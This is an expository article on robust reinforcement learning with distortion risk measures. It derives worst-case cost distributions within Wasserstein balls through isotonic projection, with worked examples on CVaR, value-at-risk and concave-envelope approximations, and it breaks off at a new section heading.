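# Worst-case cost distributions and distortion risk measures in robust reinforcement learning

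## Random costs, quantile functions and an adversary

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that responds to its actions. Robust reinforcement learning prepares the agent for an environment unlike the one it learned in. One method, which borrows from game theory and financial mathematics, adds an adversary during training. The adversary changes the probability distribution of the agent's future costs for the worse, within a fixed limit, and the agent learns to do as well as it can against the changed distribution. A risk measure, a rule that turns a random cost into a single number, determines which distributions count as worse. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) develops this method for distortion risk measures, a family that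 includes the ordinary average and the averages over worst cases that banks and insurers use.

### Costs, and the simulator that produces them

At each step the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its environment. It then takes an action chosen by its policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The environment moves to a new state, partly at random, and the agent incurs a cost that depends on the old state, the action and the new state. Lower costs are better, and a profit counts as a negative cost. In Coache and Jaimungal's experiment, each action divides the agent's wealth among eight stocks, and the agent revises the division over twelve periods spanning six months.

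The cost-to-go accounts for consequences of an action that arrive after the next step. It is the random cost of the next step plus the value of the state that follows, where the value is a number summarising the risk of everything still to come. A recursion that runs backwards from the last step computes these values. Suppose an agent decides to run a worn machine for another day. With probability 0.8 the machine survives, at no cost now or later. With probability 0.2 it breaks, the repair costs 4, and the backlog leaves the agent in a state with value 6. The cost-to-go is therefore 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2.

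Agents seldom learn such probabilities from the real system, because learning takes a great many trials. Developers instead train them in a simulator or on historical data, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists the reliance on accurate simulators among the constraints on the method's success. Coache and Jaimungal fitted their simulator, a statistical model of how share prices move together, to daily prices from autumn 2020 to the end of 2021. It can generate any number of price paths. More paths improve the agent's estimate of how the simulator behaves, but they don't make the simulator a better match for the market. The same is true of the machine example. If the machine really breaks with probability 0.3, or if some breakdowns cost 20, the agent won't learn this from a million simulated days and will run the machine too often.

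The reference distribution is the estimated distribution of the cost-to-go. An agent must decide how to weigh the possible costs if the estimate is right, and how much to distrust the estimate.

### Weighing a known distribution

Let $F(z)$ be the probability that the cost is at most $z$. The quantile function reads this relation in the other direction:

$$F^{-1}(u)=\inf\{z : F(z)\ge u\},\qquad 0<u<1.$$

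The quantile function $F^{-1}$ gives, for each level $u$, the cost not exceeded with probability $u$. It lines up the possible costs from lowest to highest along an axis from 0 to 1, where each cost takes up a length equal to its probability. For the machine, $F^{-1}(u)$ is 0 up to $u=0.8$ and 10 beyond. The quantile function can also be used to sample costs, because $F^{-1}(u)$ has distribution $F$ when $u$ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

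A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of the quantile function,

$$\rho_\gamma(F)=\int_0^1 \gamma(u)\,F^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where the distortion weight $\gamma$ is nonnegative and integrates to 1. The idea goes back to the economist Menahem Yaari, who in 1987 published what he called a dual theory of choice under risk. Expected-utility theory reshapes the outcomes, so that a loss of 200 may hurt more than twice as much as a loss of 100, and takes the probabilities as they are. Yaari's theory does the opposite. The weight on an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, and its size enters the average unaltered.

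Rawat explains the need for such measures with a choice between a certain payoff of 100 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 200. An agent that looks only at the average is indifferent. The same amounts, taken as costs, show what different weights do:

| Risk measure | Weight $\gamma(u)$ | Sure cost of 100 | Coin flip, 0 or 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere | 100 | 100 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 0 below 0.9, then 10 | 100 | 200 |
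| U-shaped | 2.5 below 0.1, then 0, then 7.5 from 0.9 | 100 | 150 |

CVaR, short for conditional value-at-risk and also known as expected shortfall, is the average of the costs above the $\alpha$-quantile. In general its weight is zero below $\alpha$ and $1/(1-\alpha)$ above. The U-shaped weight in the last row belongs to a family that Coache and Jaimungal write as

$$\gamma(u)=\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(p\,\mathbf 1_{\{u<\alpha\}}+(1-p)\,\mathbf 1_{\{u\ge\beta\}}\Big),\qquad \eta=p\alpha+(1-p)(1-\beta),$$

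where each indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table uses $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$ and $p=0.25$. Such an agent fears the worst tenth of outcomes but also gives some credit for the best tenth. With $p=0.75$ the credit outweighs the fear: the coin flip then has a risk of only 50, and the agent prefers it to the sure cost. This is not just a mathematical curiosity. Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization*, point out that cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge gambles, also leads to extra weight on both tails.

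A distortion is risk-averse if $\gamma$ never decreases with $u$, so that worse costs count at least as much as better ones. The mean is a borderline case and CVaR is a clear one. The U-shaped weight is not risk-averse, because it falls after the best outcomes before rising again. Much of the literature describes the same property through a distortion function $g$, related to the weight by $\gamma(u)=g'(1-u)$. A concave $g$ corresponds to a nondecreasing $\gamma$, and Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, recall that the risk measure is convex exactly when $g$ is concave. Convexity means that the risk of a weighted average of two random costs is never higher than the same weighted average of their separate risks.

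Some papers treat outcomes as gains rather than costs. The bad outcomes are then at the low quantile levels, so CVaR puts its weight there. Jiang and colleagues describe convex distortion functions as risk-averse, which holds for gains but not for costs.

Two properties of all distortion risk measures follow from the integral. Because $\gamma$ integrates to 1, the measures are cash additive, meaning that adding a known amount to a cost raises its risk by that amount. Because $\gamma$ is never negative, they are also monotone, meaning that a cost that never exceeds another has no greater risk.

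### How far one distribution is from another

To limit the adversary one needs a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is the root mean square gap between two quantile functions:

$$W(F,G)=\left(\int_0^1\big(F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\big)^2du\right)^{1/2}.$$

The formula comes from a transport problem. Imagine probability as sand that must be moved from the shape of $F$ to the shape of $G$, with each grain adding the square of the distance it travels to a total. The Wasserstein distance between $F$ and $G$ is the square root of the smallest possible total. For costs on a line, the best plan keeps the grains in order, moving the lowest costs under $F$ to the lowest under $G$ and so on up the scale, so the distance can be computed from the quantile functions alone. *Portfolio Optimisation within a Wasserstein Ball* (Pesenti and Jaimungal, 2020) credits this result to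 Dall'Aglio's work of 1956.

In the earlier machine example, the reference distribution $F$ gives a cost of 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. Under an alternative distribution $G$, the machine breaks more often and some breakdowns cost more. The cost is 0 with probability 0.7, 10 with probability 0.2, and 20 with probability 0.1.

| Levels $u$ | $F^{-1}(u)$ | $G^{-1}(u)$ | Squared gap |
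|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

The two gaps each cover a tenth of the axis, so the integral is $0.1\cdot100+0.1\cdot100=20$ and the distance is $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$, in the same units as the costs.

The alternative contains a cost of 20, which the reference distribution never produces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure that compares two distributions' probabilities outcome by outcome, is infinite here, so an adversary limited to a finite divergence can never introduce the expensive breakdown. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives this as its reason for using a Wasserstein limit, since a cautious agent most needs to consider the rare catastrophe missing from the estimate. A Wasserstein limit lets the adversary move probability to that outcome, and the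 distance grows in proportion to how far the probability moves.

### The agent's problem and the adversary's

Write $F_\pi$ for the reference distribution of the cost under policy $\pi$. The game is

$$\min_{\pi}\ \sup_{G\,:\,W(G,F_\pi)\le\varepsilon}\ \int_0^1\gamma(u)\,G^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

The agent picks a policy to make the risk small. Given that policy, the adversary picks the distribution with the largest risk among all those within distance $\varepsilon$ of the resulting reference distribution $F_\pi$. These distributions form a Wasserstein ball, whose centre moves whenever the policy changes. The radius $\varepsilon$ sets the adversary's strength, and at $\varepsilon=0$ the problem reduces to minimising the risk of $F_\pi$. The adversary is a maximisation inside the training procedure and represents the designer's uncertainty about the costs.

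The worst-case distribution depends on $\gamma$. Suppose the radius is $\sqrt{20}$ and the agent uses CVaR at level 0.8, the average over the worst fifth of outcomes. The reference has a risk of 10. The alternative $G$ from the table is exactly $\sqrt{20}$ away and has a risk of 15, but half of its squared distance comes from changes at levels between 0.7 and 0.8, to which this risk measure gives no weight. The adversary can do more harm by keeping the breakdown probability at 0.2 and doubling the cost of every breakdown to 20. The distance is again $\sqrt{0.2\cdot100}=\sqrt{20}$, but the risk is 20. No distribution within the radius has a higher risk, which follows from the general formula for the worst-case quantile function.

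Most earlier work on robust sequential decisions lets the adversary alter the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Coache and Jaimungal place the uncertainty directly on the distribution of the cost-to-go. This suits an agent that can sample transitions without knowing the law behind them, and it reduces the adversary's problem to one dimension, however complicated the environment. For portfolios, the simplification loses nothing even though the errors arise upstream, for example in prices. Liu and colleagues use a theorem by which a Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution of several losses becomes, for a weighted sum of them, exactly a one-dimensional ball whose radius scales with the size of the weights. For a wider class of cost functions, whose output changes at a bounded rate with their inputs, Coache and Jaimungal cite a result of Tam and Pesenti that the one-dimensional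 ball contains every distribution the upstream errors could cause. It may also contain distributions they could not cause, so the agent may guard against impossible cases.

### Risk aversion is not robustness

The formula has two dials, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, and both make an agent more cautious, which makes them easy to confuse. Risk aversion concerns how the agent weighs a distribution it takes as known. Robustness concerns doubt about whether the distribution is right. A casino's roulette wheel calls for the first without the second, as anyone can compute the odds and still dislike the gamble. For the machine, the two dials give four different assessments:

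| | Reference taken as exact ($\varepsilon=0$) | Reference in doubt ($\varepsilon=\sqrt{20}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 6.47 |
| CVaR at level 0.8 | 10 | 20 |

A risk-neutral agent can still be robust, as in the upper right cell. There, the mean gives all quantile levels the same weight, so the adversary's best move is to raise every cost by 4.47.

Risk aversion and distrust of the model are easier to separate in words than in mathematics. The 10 in the lower left cell is also the answer to a robust problem in which an adversary can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to five but cannot change the costs. The adversary makes the breakdown certain, so the mean cost is 10. Rawat notes a general equivalence of this kind between CVaR and robust problems with an adversary that reweights transitions. So a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether its author disliked risk or distrusted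 the model.

A year of maintenance records that match the simulator is a reason to shrink $\varepsilon$, but not to mind breakdowns less. Coache and Jaimungal let both the radius and the distortion depend on the state, so an agent may, for example, reduce its model doubt as the final period approaches, or change its attitude to risk when things go badly. At one point they also write that the agent's risk preferences drive $\varepsilon$, which blurs the distinction between model doubt and attitude to risk that they keep elsewhere.

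### How the approach developed

In this line of work, the Wasserstein ball first served as a constraint on the investor. Pesenti and Jaimungal considered someone who holds a benchmark portfolio and wants a less risky final wealth without straying far from the benchmark's distribution. The radius expressed how far the investor was willing to stray, and there was no adversary. *Robust Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Jaimungal, Pesenti and colleagues, 2021), later published in the *SIAM Journal on Financial Mathematics*, used the ball to constrain an adversary instead. The agent chose a strategy, and the adversary, a neural network, altered the resulting wealth distribution within the ball. With ten assets, the agent moved from the riskier holdings towards an equal split as the radius grew. The method was slow because the adversary had to train to convergence before each update of the agent.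 It also assessed only the final outcome, as seen from the start. Jaimungal and colleagues acknowledged that its strategies were therefore precommitments, which the agent might want to abandon at a later state, and they called for a version with time-consistent risk measures. Coache and Jaimungal supplied one in a 2024 paper, revised in April 2025. They apply the risk measure and the ball afresh at every step, and for risk-averse distortions an explicit quantile function replaces the trained adversary.

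## The worst cost distribution within a given distance

For a fixed policy, the adversary's problem is a maximisation with an exact solution. Given the reference distribution $F$ of the cost-to-go, the distortion weight $\gamma$ and the radius $\varepsilon$, the solution is the worst-case quantile function, which is the permitted quantile function with the largest risk.

Researchers reached this answer in stages. According to Liu and colleagues, Wozabal published closed forms in 2014 for convex risk measures in Wasserstein balls. *Inf-convolution, Optimal Allocations, and Model Uncertainty for Tail Risk Measures* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) gave explicit worst cases for risk-averse distortions and for value-at-risk, which is a single quantile. Theorem 3.2 of Coache and Jaimungal adapts a result from Pesenti and Jaimungal's portfolio problem to costs that depend on a state and an action.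 The theorem also covers weights that decrease over part of their range, such as the U-shaped weight.

### From random costs to a projection

Both the risk and the distance depend on a cost only through its quantile function, so the adversary can search over quantile functions directly. Write $\|f\|=\big(\int_0^1 f(u)^2du\big)^{1/2}$ for the root mean square size of a function. The problem is then

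$$\max_{G^{-1}\ \text{nondecreasing}}\ \int_0^1\gamma(u)\,G^{-1}(u)\,du\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|G^{-1}-F^{-1}\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Every quantile function is nondecreasing, and this restriction matters later.

Coache and Jaimungal remark that this change of variable makes the problem convex. The objective is linear in $G^{-1}$, and the average of two permitted functions is also permitted. The average is taken at each quantile level, so averaging a sure cost of 0 and a sure cost of 10 gives a sure cost of 5, whereas mixing the two distributions equally would give a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability.

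The next step replaces the hard limit on distance with a price. For a multiplier $\lambda>0$, the Lagrangian is

$$L(G^{-1},\lambda)=\int_0^1\gamma(u)\,G^{-1}(u)\,du-\lambda\Big(\|G^{-1}-F^{-1}\|^2-\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

The adversary may now leave the ball, but it pays $\lambda$ for every unit of squared distance beyond $\varepsilon^2$. Completing the square collects everything that involves $G^{-1}$ into one term:

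$$L(G^{-1},\lambda)=-\lambda\,\Big\|G^{-1}-\Big(F^{-1}+\frac{\gamma}{2\lambda}\Big)\Big\|^2+\rho_\gamma(F)+\frac{\|\gamma\|^2}{4\lambda}+\lambda\varepsilon^2 .$$

The first term is never positive, and the other three don't depend on $G^{-1}$, so for a given $\lambda$ the adversary should choose $G^{-1}$ as close as possible to the target $F^{-1}+\gamma/2\lambda$, the reference quantile function plus a multiple of the weight. If the target is nondecreasing, the adversary can match it exactly. Otherwise the best choice is the target's isotonic projection, denoted by an upward arrow, which is the nondecreasing function closest to the target in mean square.

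It remains to find the right price. Because the problem is convex and the reference itself lies strictly inside the ball (a requirement called Slater's condition), the priced problem has the same value as the original one once $\lambda$ minimises the result. The adversary also uses the whole radius. If it stopped short, it could add a small sure amount to every cost, and by cash additivity the risk would rise too. This gives Theorem 3.2:

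$$G_*^{-1}=\Big(F^{-1}+\frac{\gamma}{2\lambda^*}\Big)^{\uparrow},\qquad\text{with }\lambda^*>0\text{ such that}\quad \|G_*^{-1}-F^{-1}\|=\varepsilon .$$

The formula applies separately to each state-action pair, which has its own reference distribution. The norm $\|\gamma\|$ must be finite, as it is for every weight in the first section's table. Liu and colleagues obtain the same projection with a multiplier twice as large, so their $\gamma/\lambda$ is $\gamma/2\lambda$ here.

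### Risk-averse distortions

If $\gamma$ never decreases, the target is the sum of two nondecreasing functions, and the projection leaves it alone. The displacement $\gamma/2\lambda^*$ must have size $\varepsilon$, so $1/2\lambda^*=\varepsilon/\|\gamma\|$ and

$$G_*^{-1}(u)=F^{-1}(u)+\varepsilon\,\frac{\gamma(u)}{\|\gamma\|},\qquad \rho_\gamma(G_*)=\rho_\gamma(F)+\varepsilon\|\gamma\| .$$

Coache and Jaimungal state this as Corollary 3.3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a second proof in one line. For any distribution $G$ in the ball,

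$$\rho_\gamma(G)-\rho_\gamma(F)=\int_0^1\gamma(u)\big(G^{-1}(u)-F^{-1}(u)\big)\,du\le\|\gamma\|\,\varepsilon ,$$

with equality only when the displacement is proportional to $\gamma$. The second proof also shows that $\rho_\gamma(F)+\varepsilon\|\gamma\|$ is an upper bound for every weight, risk-averse or not. Risk aversion guarantees that the adversary can reach it.

If costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the reference quantile function is $F^{-1}(u)=u$. CVaR at level 0.9 puts a weight of 10 on the worst tenth of outcomes and zero on the rest, so $\|\gamma\|=\sqrt{0.1\cdot 100}=\sqrt{10}\approx3.162$. With a radius of 0.1, the displacement on the worst tenth is $0.1\cdot10/3.162\approx0.316$.

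| Levels $u$ | Reference costs | Worst-case costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 1.216 to 1.316 |

Nine tenths of the distribution stays where it was, and the remaining tenth moves up, leaving a gap. The risk rises from 0.95 to 1.266. If the adversary instead used the same radius to raise every cost equally, it could raise each by only 0.1, and the risk would be 1.05. The same formula gives the worst case for the machine in the first section. There, $\|\gamma\|=\sqrt5$, so the risk rises by $\sqrt{20}\cdot\sqrt5=10$, from 10 to 20.

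The rise $\varepsilon\|\gamma\|$ does not depend on the reference distribution. At this radius and level, the CVaR would rise by 0.316 for uniform costs, normal costs and the costs of the machine. Adding 0.316 to every cost would give the same CVaR, and Coache and Jaimungal note that the robust risk equals the ordinary risk of the cost plus this constant. However, this uniform shift lies more than three times as far from the reference as the radius allows, and it would raise the mean by 0.316, while the actual worst case raises it by 0.032. For a fixed radius and distortion, the constant is also the same for every policy, so it does not affect the agent's choice.

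The constant depends heavily on how narrowly the risk measure concentrates on the tail, so a radius that has little effect under one distortion can have a drastic effect under another. For CVaR, $\|\gamma\|=1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. At level 0.99, the same radius of 0.1 adds 1 to the risk, as much as the entire range of the original costs, because the adversary can put the whole perturbation on 1% of outcomes.

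The displacement at each level depends on the Wasserstein order. For order $p>1$, Liu and colleagues show that it is proportional to $\gamma^{1/(p-1)}$, and that CVaR rises by $\varepsilon(1-\alpha)^{-1/p}$. In the uniform example, CVaR rises by 0.178 at order 4 and by 1 at order 1. The rise is larger at order 1 because moves count in proportion to their length, so long moves use relatively less of the allowed distance. A worst case need not exist at order 1. If the weight climbs steadily towards level 1, the adversary can always increase the risk by concentrating on a smaller slice at the top, so the risk approaches its upper limit without reaching it. The explicit worst-case CVaR also has uses beyond CVaR. *A reverse ES (CVaR) optimization formula* (2022) relates CVaR to the mean excess loss, known to insurers as the stop-loss premium, and applies the relation to model uncertainty within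 a Wasserstein ball.

### Weights that fall somewhere

Now suppose there are four equally likely costs, 0, 0.1, 2 and 3, with weights 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. The weights average 1, as they must. They give most attention to the worst outcome and some extra credit for the best, like the U-shaped weight. The reference risk is

$$\tfrac14(1.2\cdot0+0.4\cdot0.1+0.4\cdot2+2.0\cdot3)=1.71 .$$

With $1/2\lambda=1$, adding the costs and weights gives the target 1.2, 0.5, 2.4 and 5. The target is not a quantile function because its second entry is below its first.

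An algorithm called pool adjacent violators computes the projection. It moves up the list from the lowest level. Whenever a value is smaller than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives both their average, weighted by probability. If the new average is smaller than the value of the preceding block, those merge as well. Here 1.2 and 0.5 merge into 0.85, and nothing else is out of order, so the worst-case costs are

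$$(0.85,\ 0.85,\ 2.4,\ 5).$$

The squared displacements are 0.7225, 0.5625, 0.16 and 4, which average about 1.361, so this is the worst case for a radius of $\sqrt{1.361}\approx1.167$. Its risk is 3.08. The formula for risk-averse weights, with $\|\gamma\|=1.2$, would give $1.71+1.167\cdot1.2\approx3.11$, which no distribution in the ball attains.

The two lowest costs tie at 0.85 because the weights depend on rank. The lowest cost has a weight of 1.2, so the adversary gains by raising it until it equals the next lowest. Beyond that point the two outcomes swap ranks and the weight of 1.2 moves to the other outcome, so raising the first cost further would not bring the gain the formula assumes.

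Sorting the values instead of projecting them can produce a distribution milder than the true worst case. Sampling can do this by accident: drawing a level $u$ uniformly and returning the unprojected value produces the sorted distribution, because a sample does not record its level. At the same radius, the unprojected values are about 1.17, 0.49, 2.39 and 4.94, which have a risk of only 2.97 when sorted. The designer would believe the worst case to be 3.11 while training the agent against a risk of 2.97, which is below the true worst case of 3.08.

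Falling weights don't always cause pooling. The second cost exceeds the first by 0.1, which offsets the drop in the weights as long as $1/2\lambda$ is at most 0.125. The simple formula is therefore exact in this example up to a radius of 0.15. The pooled blocks grow as the radius increases. At $1/2\lambda=6$, the target is 7.2, 2.5, 4.4 and 15. The first two values average 4.85, which is above 4.4, so the third is pooled with them and all three become 4.7.

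A continuous reference has no gaps, so any sudden drop in the weight pools some outcomes at a single cost, however small the radius. For example, suppose costs are again uniform on $[0,1]$, the radius is 0.1, and the weight is the U-shaped one from the first section, which is 2.5 on the best tenth of outcomes and 7.5 on the worst. The outcomes between levels 0.05 and 0.15, on either side of the drop, all move to a cost of 0.15. Costs in the worst tenth rise by 0.303. The risk rises from 0.725 to 0.974, and the simple formula gives a slightly higher value of 0.975.

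In these examples the multiplier came first and the radius followed. In practice the designer sets the radius and must search for the multiplier. The search has a convenient bracket. Projection preserves the average of a function, so the mean cost rises by exactly $1/2\lambda$, and a mean gap can't exceed a root mean square gap. Projection also never moves two functions further apart, which limits the displacement to $\|\gamma\|/2\lambda$. Together these facts give

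$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\gamma\|}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2\lambda^*}\ \le\ \varepsilon .$$

For the four costs, $1/2\lambda^*$ therefore lies between 0.97 and 1.17. The distance grows with $1/2\lambda$, so one can find $1/2\lambda^*$ by repeatedly halving this range, projecting once at each trial value. For a continuous distribution, Liu and colleagues divide the levels into cells, average the reference quantile function and the weight over each cell, and run the same procedure. They prove that the computed worst-case risk converges to the exact one as the cells shrink.

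A single search takes little computation, but a learning agent needs a new one for every state and action it evaluates, because each has its own reference distribution. Coache and Jaimungal warn that this can be computationally intensive. They suggest running the searches in parallel or using only risk-averse distortions, where the closed form makes the search unnecessary.

### Value-at-risk has no weight function

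Value-at-risk at level $\alpha$ is the quantile $F^{-1}(\alpha)$. It belongs to the distortion family only in a wider sense, because it has a distortion function $g$ but no ordinary weight function $\gamma$. Its $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $1-\alpha$, so by the relation $\gamma(u)=g'(1-u)$ from the first section, $\gamma$ would have to put all its weight on the single level $\alpha$. No ordinary function can do this, since the value of a function at one point does not affect its integral.

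One can approach value-at-risk by putting a weight of $1/\eta$ on the levels from $\alpha$ to $\alpha+\eta$ and letting the window narrow. But $\|\gamma\|$ is then $1/\sqrt\eta$, and the simple formula predicts a rise of $\varepsilon/\sqrt\eta$, which grows without limit. The true worst case is finite because a quantile can't rise alone. To lift the cost at level $\alpha$ to some value $v$, the adversary must also lift every cost above that level which is still below $v$. The formula that Liu and colleagues take from Liu, Mao and colleagues raises $v$ until this uses up the radius:

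$$\sup_{W(G,F)\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G)=\inf\Big\{v:\int_\alpha^1\big(v-F^{-1}(u)\big)_+^2\,du\ \ge\ \varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With uniform costs and $\alpha=0.9$, the results are close to those for CVaR:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case value-at-risk | Worst-case CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 0.01 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
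| 0.1 | 1.265 | 1.266 |

At a radius of 0.1, the value-at-risk adversary moves the whole worst tenth of outcomes to a cost of 1.265, whereas the CVaR adversary leaves it spread between 1.216 and 1.316. The two measures' growth differs more at small radii. CVaR rises in proportion to the radius, while value-at-risk in this example initially rises by $(3\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, so a radius of 0.01 adds 0.067. Slight uncertainty about the model therefore affects a single quantile more than an average over the tail.

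The usual definition of the quantile takes the lower value at a jump, so raising only the costs above level $\alpha$ leaves the $\alpha$-quantile unchanged. The adversary can get arbitrarily close to the value in the formula by also raising the costs in a small interval of levels just below $\alpha$. It attains that value exactly only if the quantile takes the upper value at a jump, a convention called upper value-at-risk.

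### Replacing the distortion by its concave envelope

A common way to handle a non-concave $g$ is to replace it with its concave envelope, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it. The envelope is a risk-averse distortion, so the closed form applies. For value-at-risk, the envelope rises linearly from 0 at 0 to 1 at $1-\alpha$ and is flat afterwards, which is the distortion function of CVaR. The replacement therefore gives the worst-case CVaR, shown in the right-hand column of the table above.

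The weight of the envelope, written $\bar\gamma$, is the isotonic projection of $\gamma$. For the four costs, the weights 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4 merge into three weights of 0.667, and the last stays at 2.0. The exact method projects the sum of the reference and the weight. The envelope method projects the weight first and adds the reference afterwards, so the gaps between the reference costs get no chance to absorb the drops. Its answer is never too low, but it may be too high:

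| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Worst-case costs | Exact risk | Formula without projection | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1, 2, 3 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.85 |
| 0.15 | 0.15, 0.15, 2.05, 3.25 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| 1.167 | 0.85, 0.85, 2.4, 5 | 3.08 | 3.11 | 3.20 |
| 6.974 | 4.7, 4.7, 4.7, 15 | 9.85 | 10.08 | 9.90 |

The envelope overstates the risk even at radius zero, where there is no adversary, because it is a different risk measure that gives no extra weight to the best outcome. Liu and colleagues prove that the overstatement at any radius is at most the overstatement at radius zero, which in this example is 0.14. Anyone who knows the reference distribution can compute this bound in advance. How much the overstatement matters depends on the size of the robust premium. For the U-shaped weight with uniform costs, the envelope gives 1.064 at a radius of 0.1, while the exact answer is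 0.974. The adversary accounts for 0.249 of the exact answer, and the envelope adds another 0.090 that does not come from doubt about the model.

Liu and colleagues also show that, for every order above 1 and every positive radius, the envelope gives the exact worst-case risk if and only if the reference quantile function is flat on each range of levels where the distortion and its envelope differ. (At points where $g$ jumps, the theorem requires the upper convention.) Pesenti, Wang and Wang had already shown that this condition is sufficient, and the new result is that it is also necessary.

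The reason is the distance limit. The original risk measure and its envelope agree on any distribution that is flat over those ranges. An adversary could therefore take the worst case for the envelope and average its costs within each range without lowering the envelope's risk. If the reference is also flat there, averaging never moves the distribution further from it, so the result stays in the ball. If the reference slopes there, flattening uses up some of the allowed distance, and the adversary can't both flatten the costs and shift them by the full amount.

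The machine from the first section meets the condition because its cost is 10 at every level above 0.8. At a radius of $\sqrt{20}$, its worst-case upper value-at-risk at level 0.8 and its worst-case CVaR are both 20. Normal and Student-t costs never meet the condition, since their quantile functions rise everywhere. Most estimated distributions won't meet it either, unless many outcomes have exactly the same cost. At order 1, flatness is still sufficient, but the two worst-case values can also be equal at particular radii without it, as they are for the upper half of uniform costs at a radius of 1/8.

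### Exact limits and quick approximations

When the envelope fails and the distortion has jumps, Liu and colleagues smooth the distortion by a method they call regularisation. They replace each quantile in the risk measure with an average over a short window of levels next to it. The smoothed measure has a proper weight function, so the isotonic projection gives its worst case. As the window width $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the worst-case risk converges to the exact value. For order 2, the error is at most a constant times $\sqrt\eta$, provided the distortion has finitely many jumps and a bounded slope between them.

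That rate can be pessimistic. In the example with uniform costs, a radius of 0.1 and value-at-risk at 0.9, the worst case is flat over the top tenth, so averaging over a window inside that stretch changes nothing. Every window narrower than about 0.086 gives exactly 1.265. Liu and colleagues saw the same effect when they minimised the gap between the 75% and 25% quantiles of a portfolio's losses. At the smaller of their two radii, the minimum fell from 0.201 with a window of 0.10 to 0.177 with a window of 0.01, and narrower windows did not change it. A separate calculation without smoothing gave the same value and portfolio.

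Where even one projection per evaluation costs too much, they offer two distributions in closed form, each with a guarantee. The first is the envelope's own worst case, $F^{-1}+\varepsilon\bar\gamma/\|\bar\gamma\|$, assessed with the original weights. Its risk is exactly $\rho_\gamma(F)+\varepsilon\|\bar\gamma\|$, and it falls short of the true worst case by no more than the envelope's overstatement at radius zero. The second starts from the reference and moves a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction

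$$D=\bar F^{-1}-F^{-1}+\varepsilon\,\frac{\bar\gamma}{\|\bar\gamma\|},$$

where $\bar F^{-1}$ is the reference quantile function with its costs averaged over each range in which the distortion and its envelope differ. It does part of the flattening that the envelope's worst case neglects. For the four costs at a radius of 1.167, the first candidate has a risk of 3.06 and the second 2.94, against the exact 3.08. At a radius of 6.974 the order reverses: the first gives 9.76, and the second comes within 0.001 of the exact 9.85.

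One can check how far the second candidate may fall short, without solving the exact problem, by comparing it with two upper bounds, $\rho_\gamma(F)+\varepsilon\|\gamma\|$ and $\rho_{\bar\gamma}(F)+\varepsilon\|\bar\gamma\|$, which are the last two columns of the earlier table. The first is tighter for small radii and the second for large ones, and for the four costs they cross at a radius of about 3.1. At intermediate radii, the resulting guarantee can be too weak to help.

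Liu and colleagues tested the approximations against a tolerance of 0.05, with costs and radii measured in standard deviations of the reference cost. For uniform costs and averages of the quantiles between 0.95 and 0.975, the first candidate's error is guaranteed to be at most 0.043 at every radius, which is within tolerance. The actual errors were 0.016 at a radius of 0.01 and 0.041 at a radius of 0.1, so the bound is loose at the smaller radius and nearly tight at the larger one. For value-at-risk at 0.99, with a reference whose quantile function jumps at exactly that level, the error was 0.043 at a radius of 0.001 and rose above the tolerance to 0.055 at a radius of 0.002.

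The hardest test used Tversky and Kahneman's distortion, which overweights both tails. For normal costs, the second candidate's guarantees ensured an error within the tolerance only up to a radius of 0.066. The largest actual error on the grid was about 0.151, three times the tolerance, so the approximation itself was too inaccurate there. For a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier upper tail, the largest error was 0.110. The guarantees held again at radii above 2.076, where the adversary may move costs by more than two standard deviations.

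Errors in the worst-case risk need not lead to bad decisions. Liu and colleagues used a mirrored version of the same distortion to compare 20,301 ways of dividing money among three assets with normally distributed losses. At an intermediate radius, the best portfolio had a worst-case risk of 0.12380. The portfolio chosen using the second closed-form candidate had a worst-case risk 0.00003 higher, and the one chosen using the envelope had a risk 0.0013 higher, or about 1%. The allocations differed more. The envelope portfolio had 52.5% in the least volatile asset, compared with 40.5% for the portfolio chosen by the exact method.

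These experiments are small, and their radii are not derived from data. According to the acknowledgements, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, helped develop the technical results and the code. For uniform costs, a reader can easily reproduce the reported errors by hand from the formula for worst-case value-at-risk. All of the tests concern a single decision, and Liu and colleagues leave sequential decisions to future research. In a sequential problem, each approximate risk becomes part of the cost-to-go one step earlier, and none of their bounds covers how these errors would accumulate.

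## The worst distribution when mean and variance are fixed

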